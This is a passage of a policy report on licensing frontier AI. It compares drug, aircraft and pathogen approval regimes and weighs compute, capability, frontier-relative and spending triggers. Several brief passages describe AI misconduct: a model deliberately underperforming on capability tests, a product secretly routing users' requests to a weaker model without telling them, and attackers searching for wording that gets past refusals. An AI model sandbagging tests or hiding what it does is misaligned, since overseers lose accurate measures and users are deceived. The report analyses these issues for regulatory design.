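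This evidence meets the weaker version of the condition, a potential risk of large-scale harm. It less clearly meets the stronger version, because it concerns what the models can do and how someone might get past their safeguards, and doesn't include an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Skill at finding software flaws also helps the people who repair them, and Anderljung and colleagues noted that it could ultimately benefit defenders more than attackers if defenders find and fix the flaws first. But waiting for a disaster to prove the risk would defeat the purpose of a preventive law.

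### Have the alternatives failed?

The hardest point to show is that other approaches are inadequate, because governments have barely tried the middle option. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU requires developers to reduce serious risks, but Just Security noted that enforcement would not begin until August 2026 and that neither the law nor its guidance specifies how much reduction is enough. Companies therefore decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable. This is a weakness, but a licensing authority would have the same problem, because it would need to know what to require of applicants.

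The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, thinks voluntary testing would be enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, test models before release since 2024, and other leading companies have since agreed to do the same. Developers could give CAISI any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before public release, without any new law. The institute fears that even a well-designed compulsory checkpoint would become a political tool for a later administration.

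Voluntary testing works only while companies cooperate. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the White House's intervention over the deployment of Mythos, because no law gave the government power to block a model. That is a strong argument for binding rules, but those rules could take the form of a supervisory authority with power to punish untested releases. Justifying licensing requires the further argument that penalties would come too late, or that companies would misjudge dangerous test results. According to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators in September 2026 wanted to combine the two approaches, with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models.

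### Are governments ready to issue licences?

Preparations for regulation are less advanced than the models. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's proposal for regulating frontier AI and found that most of what the proposal needed did not yet exist, including definitions of the thresholds and the institutions that would assess models. OpenAI proposed an evaluator that could not block a release, and eight days later Anthropic proposed giving the government that power. Both plans need agreed tests, but mistakes in the tests matter more under Anthropic's because failing a test could keep a product off the market.

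The government's decisions do not show that it has such tests. The June order followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold, according to Transformer. In August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models but kept it secret, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials apply the framework consistently.

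Staffing is better than it was in 2023, since CAISI now has experience testing frontier models. But testing a model is different from ruling on a safety case and defending a decision to refuse a license. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants independent oversight before deployment, accepts that such oversight may require building a supply of outside evaluators.

Smaller developers are also poorly protected, and licensing is only part of the reason. When Fable 5 first came out, it passed requests that seemed to involve distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's answers) to a weaker model without telling the user. Stimson reports that AI researchers were shocked. Anthropic made this choice itself, so large companies can hold back smaller ones even where no licence exists. A licensing law could make this worse by adding costs, or better by attaching conditions about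 fair access.

The sharpest public disagreement is between Amodei and David Sacks, a technology investor and President Trump's choice to advise on AI. Amodei wants the government to treat frontier models like aircraft, with compulsory technical tests. He would also require outside audits and let governments shut down systems that pose unacceptable risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power* (2026). Anthropic would have to obey these rules, but it could afford them more easily than a new competitor. Sacks called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval and an advantage for China, and argued that AI was too powerful to centralise, Fortune (2026) reported.

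Sacks's warning about queues is reasonable while the government has few testers and no settled tests, although hiring staff and setting deadlines could shorten the queues. But the warning does not address the claim that some models are too dangerous for their developers alone to decide whether to release them. Transformer accepted that claim about Mythos and still condemned how the government intervened. Many people who think some models are that dangerous also think the government is unprepared, so the practical disagreement is about what to do until it is ready.

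The case for simply waiting is weaker after June, when the government restricted two models despite the lack of standards, leaving the developer with no published test to pass. Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, concluded that the US already had a licensing regime and did not want to admit it. Congress could instead fund the tests and staff first and specify in law when licensing would begin. This would give companies time to prepare and limit what officials could demand before then.

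## Does the approval of drugs, aircraft and pathogen research carry over to AI?

Advocates of licensing often point to industries where the government already decides what companies may sell, and medicine is their favourite example. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, reports that 43 submissions to a 2023 US government inquiry into AI accountability mentioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as an inspiration. Other proposals borrow from the certification of aircraft and the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Whether any of these systems suits AI depends on what officials would test, what harm they would test for, and whether the product would stay the same after they approved it.

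Approval regulation ties a licence to the results of experiments on the product. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued that it works best when the product has clear boundaries, officials know which harms to look for, testing does not spread the harm, and one company is responsible for the outcome. Drugs come close to meeting all four conditions.

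### How a drug reaches the market

In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. As Salvador recounts in *Certified Safe*, Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. In 1962 the agency gained more time and the power to demand proof that a drug works. By then thalidomide, a treatment for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the US.

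Today a company starts with laboratory and animal studies. Before it gives the drug to people, it must send the FDA the animal data, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the trial. Officials have 30 days to review these, and can delay or stop a trial that would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. The trials then grow in stages, as the FDA's *Step 3* describes:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
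|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Gather more safety data and plan the larger trial | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug helps, and find rarer side effects | 25 to 30% |

At these rates, only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter trials get past the third phase. The company and the FDA agree in advance on endpoints, the outcomes used to judge whether a trial has succeeded. Some are surrogate endpoints, which stand in for an outcome that would take too long to observe. A cancer trial might measure whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see how long patients live. FDA reviewers then take six to ten months to weigh the drug's benefits against its risks. After approval, the agency keeps collecting reports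 of side effects, and some companies run further trials with several thousand patients.

### Why a model is harder to test

Carpenter and Ezell concluded that a simple version of this system would be a poor fit for frontier AI. One reason is that the product is hard to define. Anna Lenhart and Sarah Myers West note in the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that a drug is a fixed object. Its maker seeks approval to treat a particular condition. A frontier model comes with filters, instructions and connections to other software, and changing any of these can change what it does. For example, Mythos and Fable 5 share an underlying model but pose different risks.

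A general-purpose model also has no single use. Stein and Dunlop illustrate the FDA's process with imaginary software that guides a robotic arm to a patient's vein to take blood. Its developer tests it on 50 patients at each of 15 sites, aiming for 98% accuracy. The result helps predict how well the software will work elsewhere because the arm will do the same task in every hospital. A model that performed equally well on 750 legal questions could still give dangerous advice about medicines.

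Carpenter and Ezell also thought the harms were too uncertain. They called this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, meaning that nobody can put reliable probabilities on what might happen. Drug trials mostly deal with risks that statisticians can estimate. If none of 3,000 typical patients suffers a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident that it affects no more than about one patient in 1,000. If a model refused all 3,000 harmful requests in a test, the same calculation would not apply to attackers, because they don't choose their requests at random. They search for wording that works and then share it.

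Tests for dangerous capabilities resemble the surrogate endpoints used in drug trials, such as tumour shrinkage, because a virology exam measures a model's knowledge and not the number of biological attacks it would cause. Doctors can check whether patients whose tumours shrink also live longer, but nobody has comparable records linking exam scores to attacks, and regulation is meant to prevent the attacks that would supply them. Officials could still learn from an exam that a model knows something alarming, but they would struggle to say which score is safe.

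Carpenter and Ezell were also concerned that the risks might spread. A drug trial mainly endangers volunteers, whereas a model that helps someone release a virus endangers people who have never used it. A model is also harder to recall. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and eventually recovered the remaining 234 gallons of the poisonous medicine, but it could not have recovered a file that people had copied around the world.

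Finally, officials would be regulating an activity that many companies and users share. Criminals reportedly used GPT-4 to write code for stealing personal information, and Stein and Dunlop asked whether the danger arose in training, when the model learned to program, or at release, when the developer let it answer such requests. A company that adapts a model or connects it to other software can add to the danger. Officials would miss these changes if they assessed only the original developer, but assessing everyone could mean thousands of applications.

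Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval regulation permanently. They thought governments could learn from other forms of AI regulation, and that better tests would help overcome some of the obstacles.

### What the drug system still offers

Stein and Dunlop, who interviewed 20 experts, were more optimistic. They compared foundation models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices and judged the models at least as complex, more novel and potentially as dangerous. In their view, approval works best when officials can already identify a risk but it has not yet spread. For a foundation model, they thought this was just before wide release. The developer would submit the results of its own tests, outside audits and small supervised trials. High-risk uses such as medicine could need a separate approval.

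They admitted that the standards for such a decision did not exist. Until they did, the regulator would mainly require disclosure and exploratory evidence, and it would set firmer pass marks as the tests improved. This is a practical way to begin, but an early approval would mean that the company had shown its evidence to officials, not that the model was safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself later found that tests of foundation models could not establish safety on their own, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

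Stein and Dunlop also suggested an equivalent of clinical trials, in which a developer would first release a model to a small group, such as vetted researchers. This would probably catch ordinary faults, but it would reveal less about criminal use, because vetted researchers are unlikely to attempt it unless asked. A trial as long as a drug trial would also be impractical, because the third phase alone takes at least a year and a frontier model might be out of date by then.

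Lenhart and Myers West took no position on whether AI needs a new agency. Drawing on a meeting of experts on medicine, law and computing, they argued that the FDA's methods fit applications much better than base models, because officials can check whether a finished product works and is safe for its intended use. They thought it might be impossible to identify all of a base model's harms in advance. They suggested looking instead to financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, and requiring developers to document their models so that others could assess the applications.

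This advice works well for software that screens job applicants or reads X-rays, but less well for the dangers that led people to propose frontier licensing. A criminal who wants help with a weapon can ask the chatbot directly, so there may be no separate application to regulate. Stein and Dunlop sensibly proposed that officials assess the model itself for risks common to many uses and leave other risks to the regulators of particular industries. Officials could then concentrate on a few severe dangers when assessing the model, instead of trying to certify it for everything.

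Both studies cite the knowledge that FDA approval produces as a benefit. Companies had little reason to study their drugs thoroughly until they needed the results to enter the market. Approval also gives officials the most influence when a company most wants to cooperate. Lenhart and Myers West observed that the FDA's power drops sharply once a drug is on sale, while large technology companies can treat fines as a routine cost. These advantages would carry over to AI even if the first tests were crude, as long as officials could actually refuse permission.

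Drug approval also considers benefits, which is why the FDA can accept severe side effects in a medicine for a deadly disease. Lenhart and Myers West wanted AI companies to provide evidence of benefits too, although they recognised that makers of general-purpose systems rarely make claims specific enough to test. A patient who accepts a drug's risks usually also hopes to gain from it, but the victims of an AI-assisted attack might gain nothing from the model. The model's usefulness to customers would therefore be a weaker reason to accept the risk.

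The FDA also regulates products that change. It lets makers of medical software agree on a plan in advance for certain updates, which can then be released without new approval. A new use still requires it. A similar plan could spare AI developers from seeking permission for every small correction, but it could not cover abilities that users discover, so monitoring would have to continue. Even narrower medical systems need monitoring. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Biomedicine* calls for repeated checks of how AI performs where it is used and says that large language models need special methods of evaluation.

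### Aircraft and the agreed list of requirements

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the requirements a new aircraft must meet before anyone tests it. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. After the manufacturer presents its design and applies, officials set the certification basis, the list of requirements for that aircraft. They can add special conditions for novel features and accept an unusual design that achieves the same level of safety in another way. The manufacturer then plans how to show that the aircraft meets each requirement, by test, analysis, inspection or simulation.

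While the company prepares to build the aircraft, FAA officials audit its factory. They later check the prototypes against the design and oversee flight tests. If the aircraft meets every requirement, the agency issues a type certificate, which approves the design. A separate production certificate allows the company to manufacture the aircraft in quantity.

Salvador based a scheme for AI mainly on this process, partly because the two industries develop products in similar stages. In both, a company spends heavily to build something that engineers can test before the public uses it. The certification basis is probably the most useful part to borrow. It would let officials write requirements for an unfamiliar model without waiting for a standard that fits every model, and stop a developer from choosing its tests after seeing the results.

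Filling in the list would be much harder for AI. Engineers can calculate the forces on a wing and test whether it withstands them, and investigators have spent decades tracing crashes to their causes. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how models fail. Salvador acknowledged that officials would struggle to write a comprehensive list and to find experiments that prove a model meets each item. So an agreed list could make decisions more predictable, but a model that met every item might still be unsafe.

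The FAA's record is impressive, but it also shows why approved products need continued scrutiny. In 2024, Salvador counted only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. This figure excludes the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA had approved the aircraft as an update of an older design, and new flight-control software contributed to both crashes.

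A major change to a certified design needs its own approval, according to the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process*. This rule would suit AI, but someone has to decide which changes are major. The FDA has had similar trouble with medical devices. It has a faster route for devices that resemble ones already on the market, and Stein and Dunlop cite research showing that successive devices can drift from the one that officials originally approved. The same could happen with AI models if officials compared each version only with the one before. Four successive 19% increases in training compute, for instance, would double the total without any step reaching 20%. Officials should instead compare each new version with the last one they fully tested.

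Production certificates matter less for AI because copies of a model are identical, so there are no manufacturing faults to guard against. Officials would instead need to know whether customers were using the approved version. A digital fingerprint of the weights could confirm that, but it would not show whether the company had removed a filter or connected the model to new software.

Aircraft certification also leaves most deliberate misuse to other systems, such as airport screening for weapons. A licence for an AI model would similarly need to work alongside checks on the people who can use its most dangerous abilities or get hold of its weights.

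### Pathogens and the control of dangerous work

American rules for dangerous pathogens concentrate on such checks. As Congress required, the Federal Select Agent Program oversees research on germs and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. A laboratory needs a registration certificate before it can possess, use or transfer a listed agent. The Attorney General also assesses the security risks of the organisations and people involved, under rules that appear on vLex. Although the law calls this registration, it works as licensing, because officials can refuse permission.

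The controls continue after a laboratory registers. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections and, according to its statistics, denied 18 people access to listed agents. Officials can immediately stop some or all of a laboratory's work if an inspection finds serious problems. The strictest duties apply to Tier 1, the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. Certain experiments, such as some that make an agent resistant to treatment, need separate approval.

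Officials who oversee pathogen research mainly assess people, buildings and procedures. They do not certify that a pathogen is safe to sell, so their system is a poor guide to whether a company should release a model. It is a good guide to the conditions of a development licence, which could include background checks for staff who can copy the weights, regular security inspections and special permission for risky experiments, none of which depends on a test that proves the model harmless.

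Pathogens are also closer to AI than drugs or aircraft are in that a stolen sample can multiply. Recovering the original vial may achieve little, just as recovering one stolen copy of a model would not remove the others. Secure storage is therefore more useful than a recall in both cases. But a laboratory can keep germs in a locked freezer, while AI companies need to run their models on networks of computers, often for millions of customers, so officials could not simply copy the rules for laboratories.

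The burden on research is another reason for care. The executive order that created Tier 1 warned that costly, complicated and poorly coordinated oversight could discourage legitimate work, according to the text on CustomsMobile. Anderljung and colleagues shared this concern about AI safety research. Focusing the strictest checks on people who can copy a model's weights would limit this problem, since many researchers could study the model on the company's servers without being able to copy them.

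The system's greatest advantage is that scientists can name the agents that worry them. Past outbreaks and laboratory studies show which ones cause serious disease, and an agent's basic identity stays the same even as samples evolve. The government still reviews its list of agents that threaten animals and plants every two years (Justia, *Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service December 17, 2024*, 2024). Frontier models change much faster, and officials cannot list a model by name before anyone has built it. An AI law would therefore have to define the models or companies it covers by features that officials can recognise in advance.

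## What should bring a model or a developer under the rules?

Every registration or licensing law needs a trigger, the measurable fact that brings a model or a developer under it. The main candidates are the compute used in training, the model's measured capabilities, its distance from the best models of the day, and the size or spending of the company. A developer can work out its compute and spending in advance, but neither is closely tied to danger. Capability is a better guide, but nobody can measure it before the model exists.

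### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate the training compute of a language model with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

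Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Training it takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above a threshold of 10^25 and below one of 10^26. To reach the higher threshold, the company would need about 83 trillion tokens or a model about four times as large. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that renting the chips for a 10^26 run would cost about $70 million, so this run would cost about $17 million, excluding staff and experiments.

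The formula covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Opinions differ on whether to count later stages. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would leave out later training, because it usually added only about 1% to the total and developers would have to recalculate the total for every variant. The choice can matter for models near a threshold. A model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10^24 of later training exceeds 10^25 under the EU's method but not under Heim and Koessler's.

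Other cases are harder to settle. Long training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so a regulator must decide whether to count the repeated work. Some future models may keep learning after release. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also imagined a regulated model discovering a more efficient design, which its developer uses to train a new model below the threshold. They thought lawmakers could answer such questions, but American states might answer them differently, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

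### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that training compute was the best measure for deciding which models to examine more closely. More training compute generally lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they fail when many people rely on them. Because none of these links is exact, Heim and Koessler called compute a very crude proxy for risk.

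They preferred compute for practical reasons. Developers can estimate it early, and a cloud provider can check the total without seeing their data or design. Compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer might easily train a model to do badly on a particular test, but using less compute with the same methods produces a worse model. And because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small companies.

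Heim and Koessler thought the duties should be lighter when the measure that triggers them is cruder. A developer that crosses a compute threshold might have to notify the government, test the model, assess its risks and, as a precaution, protect the weights. The test results would determine which safeguards it needed, and it could drop the precautions if the model turned out to be harmless. Similarly, American environmental officials check the concentration of a pollutant before deciding whether to study its effects in detail.

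By this reasoning, compute alone can justify registration. It could also determine who must apply for a licence, but not who gets one. Having to apply is itself a heavy burden if the developer must wait for an answer. Heim and Koessler wanted higher thresholds for stricter duties.

### Hooker's objections

The computer scientist Sara Hooker was much more sceptical in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She pointed out that no government had explained why it had chosen 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another number. Researchers were bad at predicting which abilities would appear at which scale, so nobody could tell whether a threshold was in the right place. Some known problems, such as toxic output and leaks of private training data, already occurred in models far below either threshold.

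Her main evidence was that small models had started to beat large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many. This comparison overstates the problem for a compute threshold, because Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the rule of thumb, training Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24. The better model still used only about a fifth of the compute, which supports Hooker, but the gap in compute is much smaller than the gap in parameters.

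Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had not paid enough attention to what thresholds are for. They argued that a first filter can catch some harmless models, because later tests will clear them. This is a good answer for models above the threshold, but it does not help with dangerous models below it, which would never undergo the later tests.

### Why compute has become a worse guide

Developers have since found several ways to improve models without a matching increase in training compute. The most familiar is better algorithms, which Heim and Koessler expected to weaken the link between compute and capability gradually. That link may now be weakening faster. OpenAI recently published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that this loss had been falling about seven times faster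 since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Loss figures alone do not show how much of the acceleration came from better methods rather than more compute.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at problems, has also become more important. OpenAI used it heavily for o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan noted that o1-mini, a much smaller version almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

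Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements after pre-training could be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, and suggested that regulators could set the compute threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin. If the estimates are right, that margin would cover many of these gains but not the largest.

A model can also improve when its user runs it with more compute, for example by having it reason for longer or write many answers and pick the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that a model below a training threshold could in this way become as powerful as those above it. The gains have limits, since a model at the level of GPT-4 probably could not make good use of 100,000 times as much compute. A law that counted this compute would have to consider how each customer used the model, which the developer may not know at release.

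Distillation is another way to stay below a threshold, because it can produce similar capabilities with much less compute, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. The small model's developer might then fall outside rules that cover the large model's developer.

The best evidence that a threshold of 10^26 operations misses important models came from Anthropic on 4 December 2026. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used fewer than 10^26 training operations, and that some had used considerably fewer. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN attributed the same figure to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*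 (2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. backslashN also reported that the totals include reinforcement learning, so leaving it out does not explain why they are so low.

The statement covers most but not all of the models. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov noted that it could be true even if Mythos and Fable, the most powerful Claude models, used more than 10^26 operations. A law with that threshold might therefore cover the models that caused the most alarm in 2026 but miss others that are nearly as powerful.

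According to IT之家, McCandlish also warned that a 10^26 threshold could miss capable models and said it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believed Anthropic trained its models more efficiently.

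Lowering the compute threshold is only a partial solution, because algorithms will keep improving. It also brings more companies under the rules, and compute is getting cheaper anyway. Heim and Koessler cited research showing that the compute a dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every two years. They thought that this, like better defences or growing familiarity with older models, could justify raising a threshold, so a regulator cannot simply lower it each year to match algorithmic progress.

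### Measuring what a model can do

A law could instead apply to models that show a dangerous capability in testing, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It would cover small, efficient models as well as large, inefficient ones, because the test would not depend on how the developer achieved the result.

The main drawback of a capability trigger is that it cannot impose security rules from the start of training, because a developer cannot test a model it hasn't trained. Small changes in the wording of a question can also change test results. A company might choose easy tests or train its model to do badly, and some researchers worry that a model could deliberately underperform. Heim and Koessler therefore wanted a compute filter to select models for capability tests, which would then help determine the safeguards each model needed.

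Ball and Ramakrishnan added that a capability trigger would give companies a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities. If discovering that a model can deceive people brings its developer under a costly law, the developer has less reason to investigate. A company already covered by the law on other grounds would not have this incentive. This is a strong objection to relying on companies' own tests. It is weaker if a government can run the tests, though officials would still need some other trigger to know which models to test.

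Effective compute is a compromise between the two measures. It adjusts training compute for better algorithms by estimating how much compute an older method would have needed to reach the same performance. A model that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP but performed as well as an older design trained with 10^26 FLOP would count as 10^26. Heim and Koessler thought the measure was useful inside companies but advised regulators against it for now, because researchers did not agree on which performance to measure or when. Verifying the figure might also require companies to reveal their algorithmic progress.

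In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers compare models by perplexity, another way of expressing pre-training loss (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Companies would agree on limits that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. He proposed this as a commitment by companies, but a legislature could use the same measure as a trigger. Perplexity would reflect improvements in algorithms, which training compute does not, and developers could measure it before they started reinforcement learning.

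Regulators would need a common set of text on which to measure perplexity. OpenAI measured it on its own private code, so other companies cannot compare their results directly. Perplexity also does not account for reinforcement learning, and a trigger based on it would have treated GPT-4o and o3 as equals. Lorica noted Anthropic's concern that limits on pre-training would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

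Some developers might also manipulate perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) joked that someone could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was. They still thought perplexity limits could be useful alongside other measures.

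### Keeping up with the frontier

A relative trigger moves as the best models improve. For example, a law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one so far. The 200-billion-parameter model above would be covered if the largest model had used 10^26 FLOP, but exempt if it had used 5 × 10^26, which would raise the threshold to 5 × 10^25. Hooker suggested automatically setting the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year, and using an index of several measures instead of compute alone.

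*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, covers models no more than a year behind the best. A company that matched last year's best model with a tenth of the compute would still be covered, whereas a definition based on compute might exempt it. Someone would need to compare models on a common set of tests, but these could measure general ability, which is easier to test than whether a model is dangerous.

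Relative triggers suit a regulator that mainly wants to study unfamiliar models, and they keep its workload fairly steady. They work less well for controlling known dangers, because a model is still as dangerous after rivals overtake it. A law could keep a model under the rules once it had been among the leaders, but it would still miss a new model that reached the same dangerous level two years later.

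Developers would also have trouble predicting whether a relative rule applied to them. Companies usually keep their training compute secret, and a competitor might finish a much larger model while a developer's own model was still in training. A regulator could publish the threshold every few months and apply it to training runs that start afterwards. It would need the leading companies to report on their models, including unreleased ones.

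### Regulating the company

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the White House, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed regulating companies rather than models. Their illustrative rule would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to do so in the current one. Only work on general-purpose models with roughly human-level abilities or better would count towards the total.

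Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that many of the risks arise from the company as a whole. Spies could steal a training method without copying any model, and an employee could sabotage the systems that monitor safety. A company might own a capable autonomous model without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with that knowledge, and the two could be riskier together than apart. Many small models working together could also be dangerous, even if each was below a compute threshold.

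Some scholars who favor basing the trigger on the developer rather than the model have compared frontier AI to banking, where a failure in a company's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. American law therefore regulates many financial institutions by their size and other characteristics. Companies also change more slowly than models, so lawmakers would not have to revise a company-based trigger as often.

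With an entity-based rule, lawmakers could also avoid deciding what counts as a new model. McKernon and colleagues needed model families and a 20% rule to decide this. A company could instead report regularly on any major new capabilities it had found, and sooner if it was about to make a decision that could greatly increase the risk. This works well for disclosure, or for a licence that covers the whole company. If each model needed its own licence, officials would still have to decide when a changed model needed new approval.

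A company might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan replied that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one. They also thought such tricks would be obvious with only five to ten frontier developers in the US.

Ball and Ramakrishnan took more seriously the risk of missing dangerous models from smaller companies. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the chips for a 10^26-operation training run cost about $70 million, so a company could pay for several such runs and still spend less than $1 billion. If dangerous abilities spread widely, a small developer might match an older frontier model for even less. Ball and Ramakrishnan admitted they had no very good answer to this. They thought strict controls on possessing powerful models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international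 cooperation, so they favoured investing heavily in defences. They still expected the largest companies to pose distinctive risks that justified separate rules.

A spending trigger would also cover a rich company whose models were well behind the frontier. This matters less for a reporting duty than for a licence, but a $1 billion threshold is a poor substitute for evidence that any particular product is dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan were also open to mixed designs. For instance, training a single model with 10^26 FLOP could bring a company under the rules, and the duties could then apply to everything risky it did.

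### How many models would each threshold cover?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models above several thresholds. They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, estimated how much of it would go into training released models, and divided this among large and small models in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023. They ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the middle forecast, with the range for 90% of the runs in brackets:

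| Year | All models so far above 10^25 FLOP | All models so far above 10^26 FLOP | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

With a fixed threshold, the number of new models that cross it also rises each year. In the middle forecast, 32 models cross 10^25 in 2026 and 48 in 2028. A regulator that starts with enough staff could soon have too few. By contrast, the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest model stays at around 15 a year.

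The forecasts are rough. The ranges contain the real counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning fitted their model to data from the same years. Many of the training compute figures in the database they used are also estimates. Anthropic says outsiders have generally overestimated its training compute, so the real number of models above 10^26 at the end of 2026 may be lower than they forecast.

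The numbers also don't directly show how much work a regulator would have. One company can release many models, and some of the forecast models might never be sold in the country that made the law. But a law might also cover companies that modify existing models, which Kumar and Manning did not count.

### Who is wrongly caught and who is missed?

Each trigger makes different mistakes:

| Trigger | Wrongly caught | Wrongly missed |
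|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A large model with no dangerous abilities | An efficient or distilled model below the line |
| Measured capability | A model that does well on a test but adds little real danger | A model that nobody tested properly, or that is still in training |
| Distance from the best | A leading model at a time when none is dangerous | An older or cheaper model that can still do serious harm |
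| Company spending | A big spender with mediocre models | A small company with a dangerous model |

These mistakes matter more under licensing than under registration. A company that has to register a harmless model loses some staff time, so a legislature can set a low threshold for registration. A company that needs a licence for a harmless model could lose months of sales while it waits. Missing a dangerous model is also a more serious failure under licensing, because licensing is meant to prevent harm.

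Combining triggers can reduce the number of harmless models a law covers but increase the number of dangerous ones it misses, or the reverse. If a law applies only to models above 10^25 FLOP from companies that spend over $1 billion, it spares small developers but misses any dangerous model they build. If either condition is enough, the law covers small developers whose models exceed 10^25 FLOP, but also many harmless models. It could then use capability tests to exempt the harmless models from the stricter duties.

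Suppose a company that spends $200 million a year trains the 200-billion-parameter model and makes it exceptionally good at breaking into computer networks. A spending threshold of $1 billion and a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would both miss it. A compute threshold of 10^25 would cover it, and a capability test could then reveal the danger. If a competitor later distilled the same skill into a model that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, only a capability trigger or a relative trigger based on performance might cover it, and officials would first have to learn that the model existed.

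## How do tiered schemes match duties to risk?

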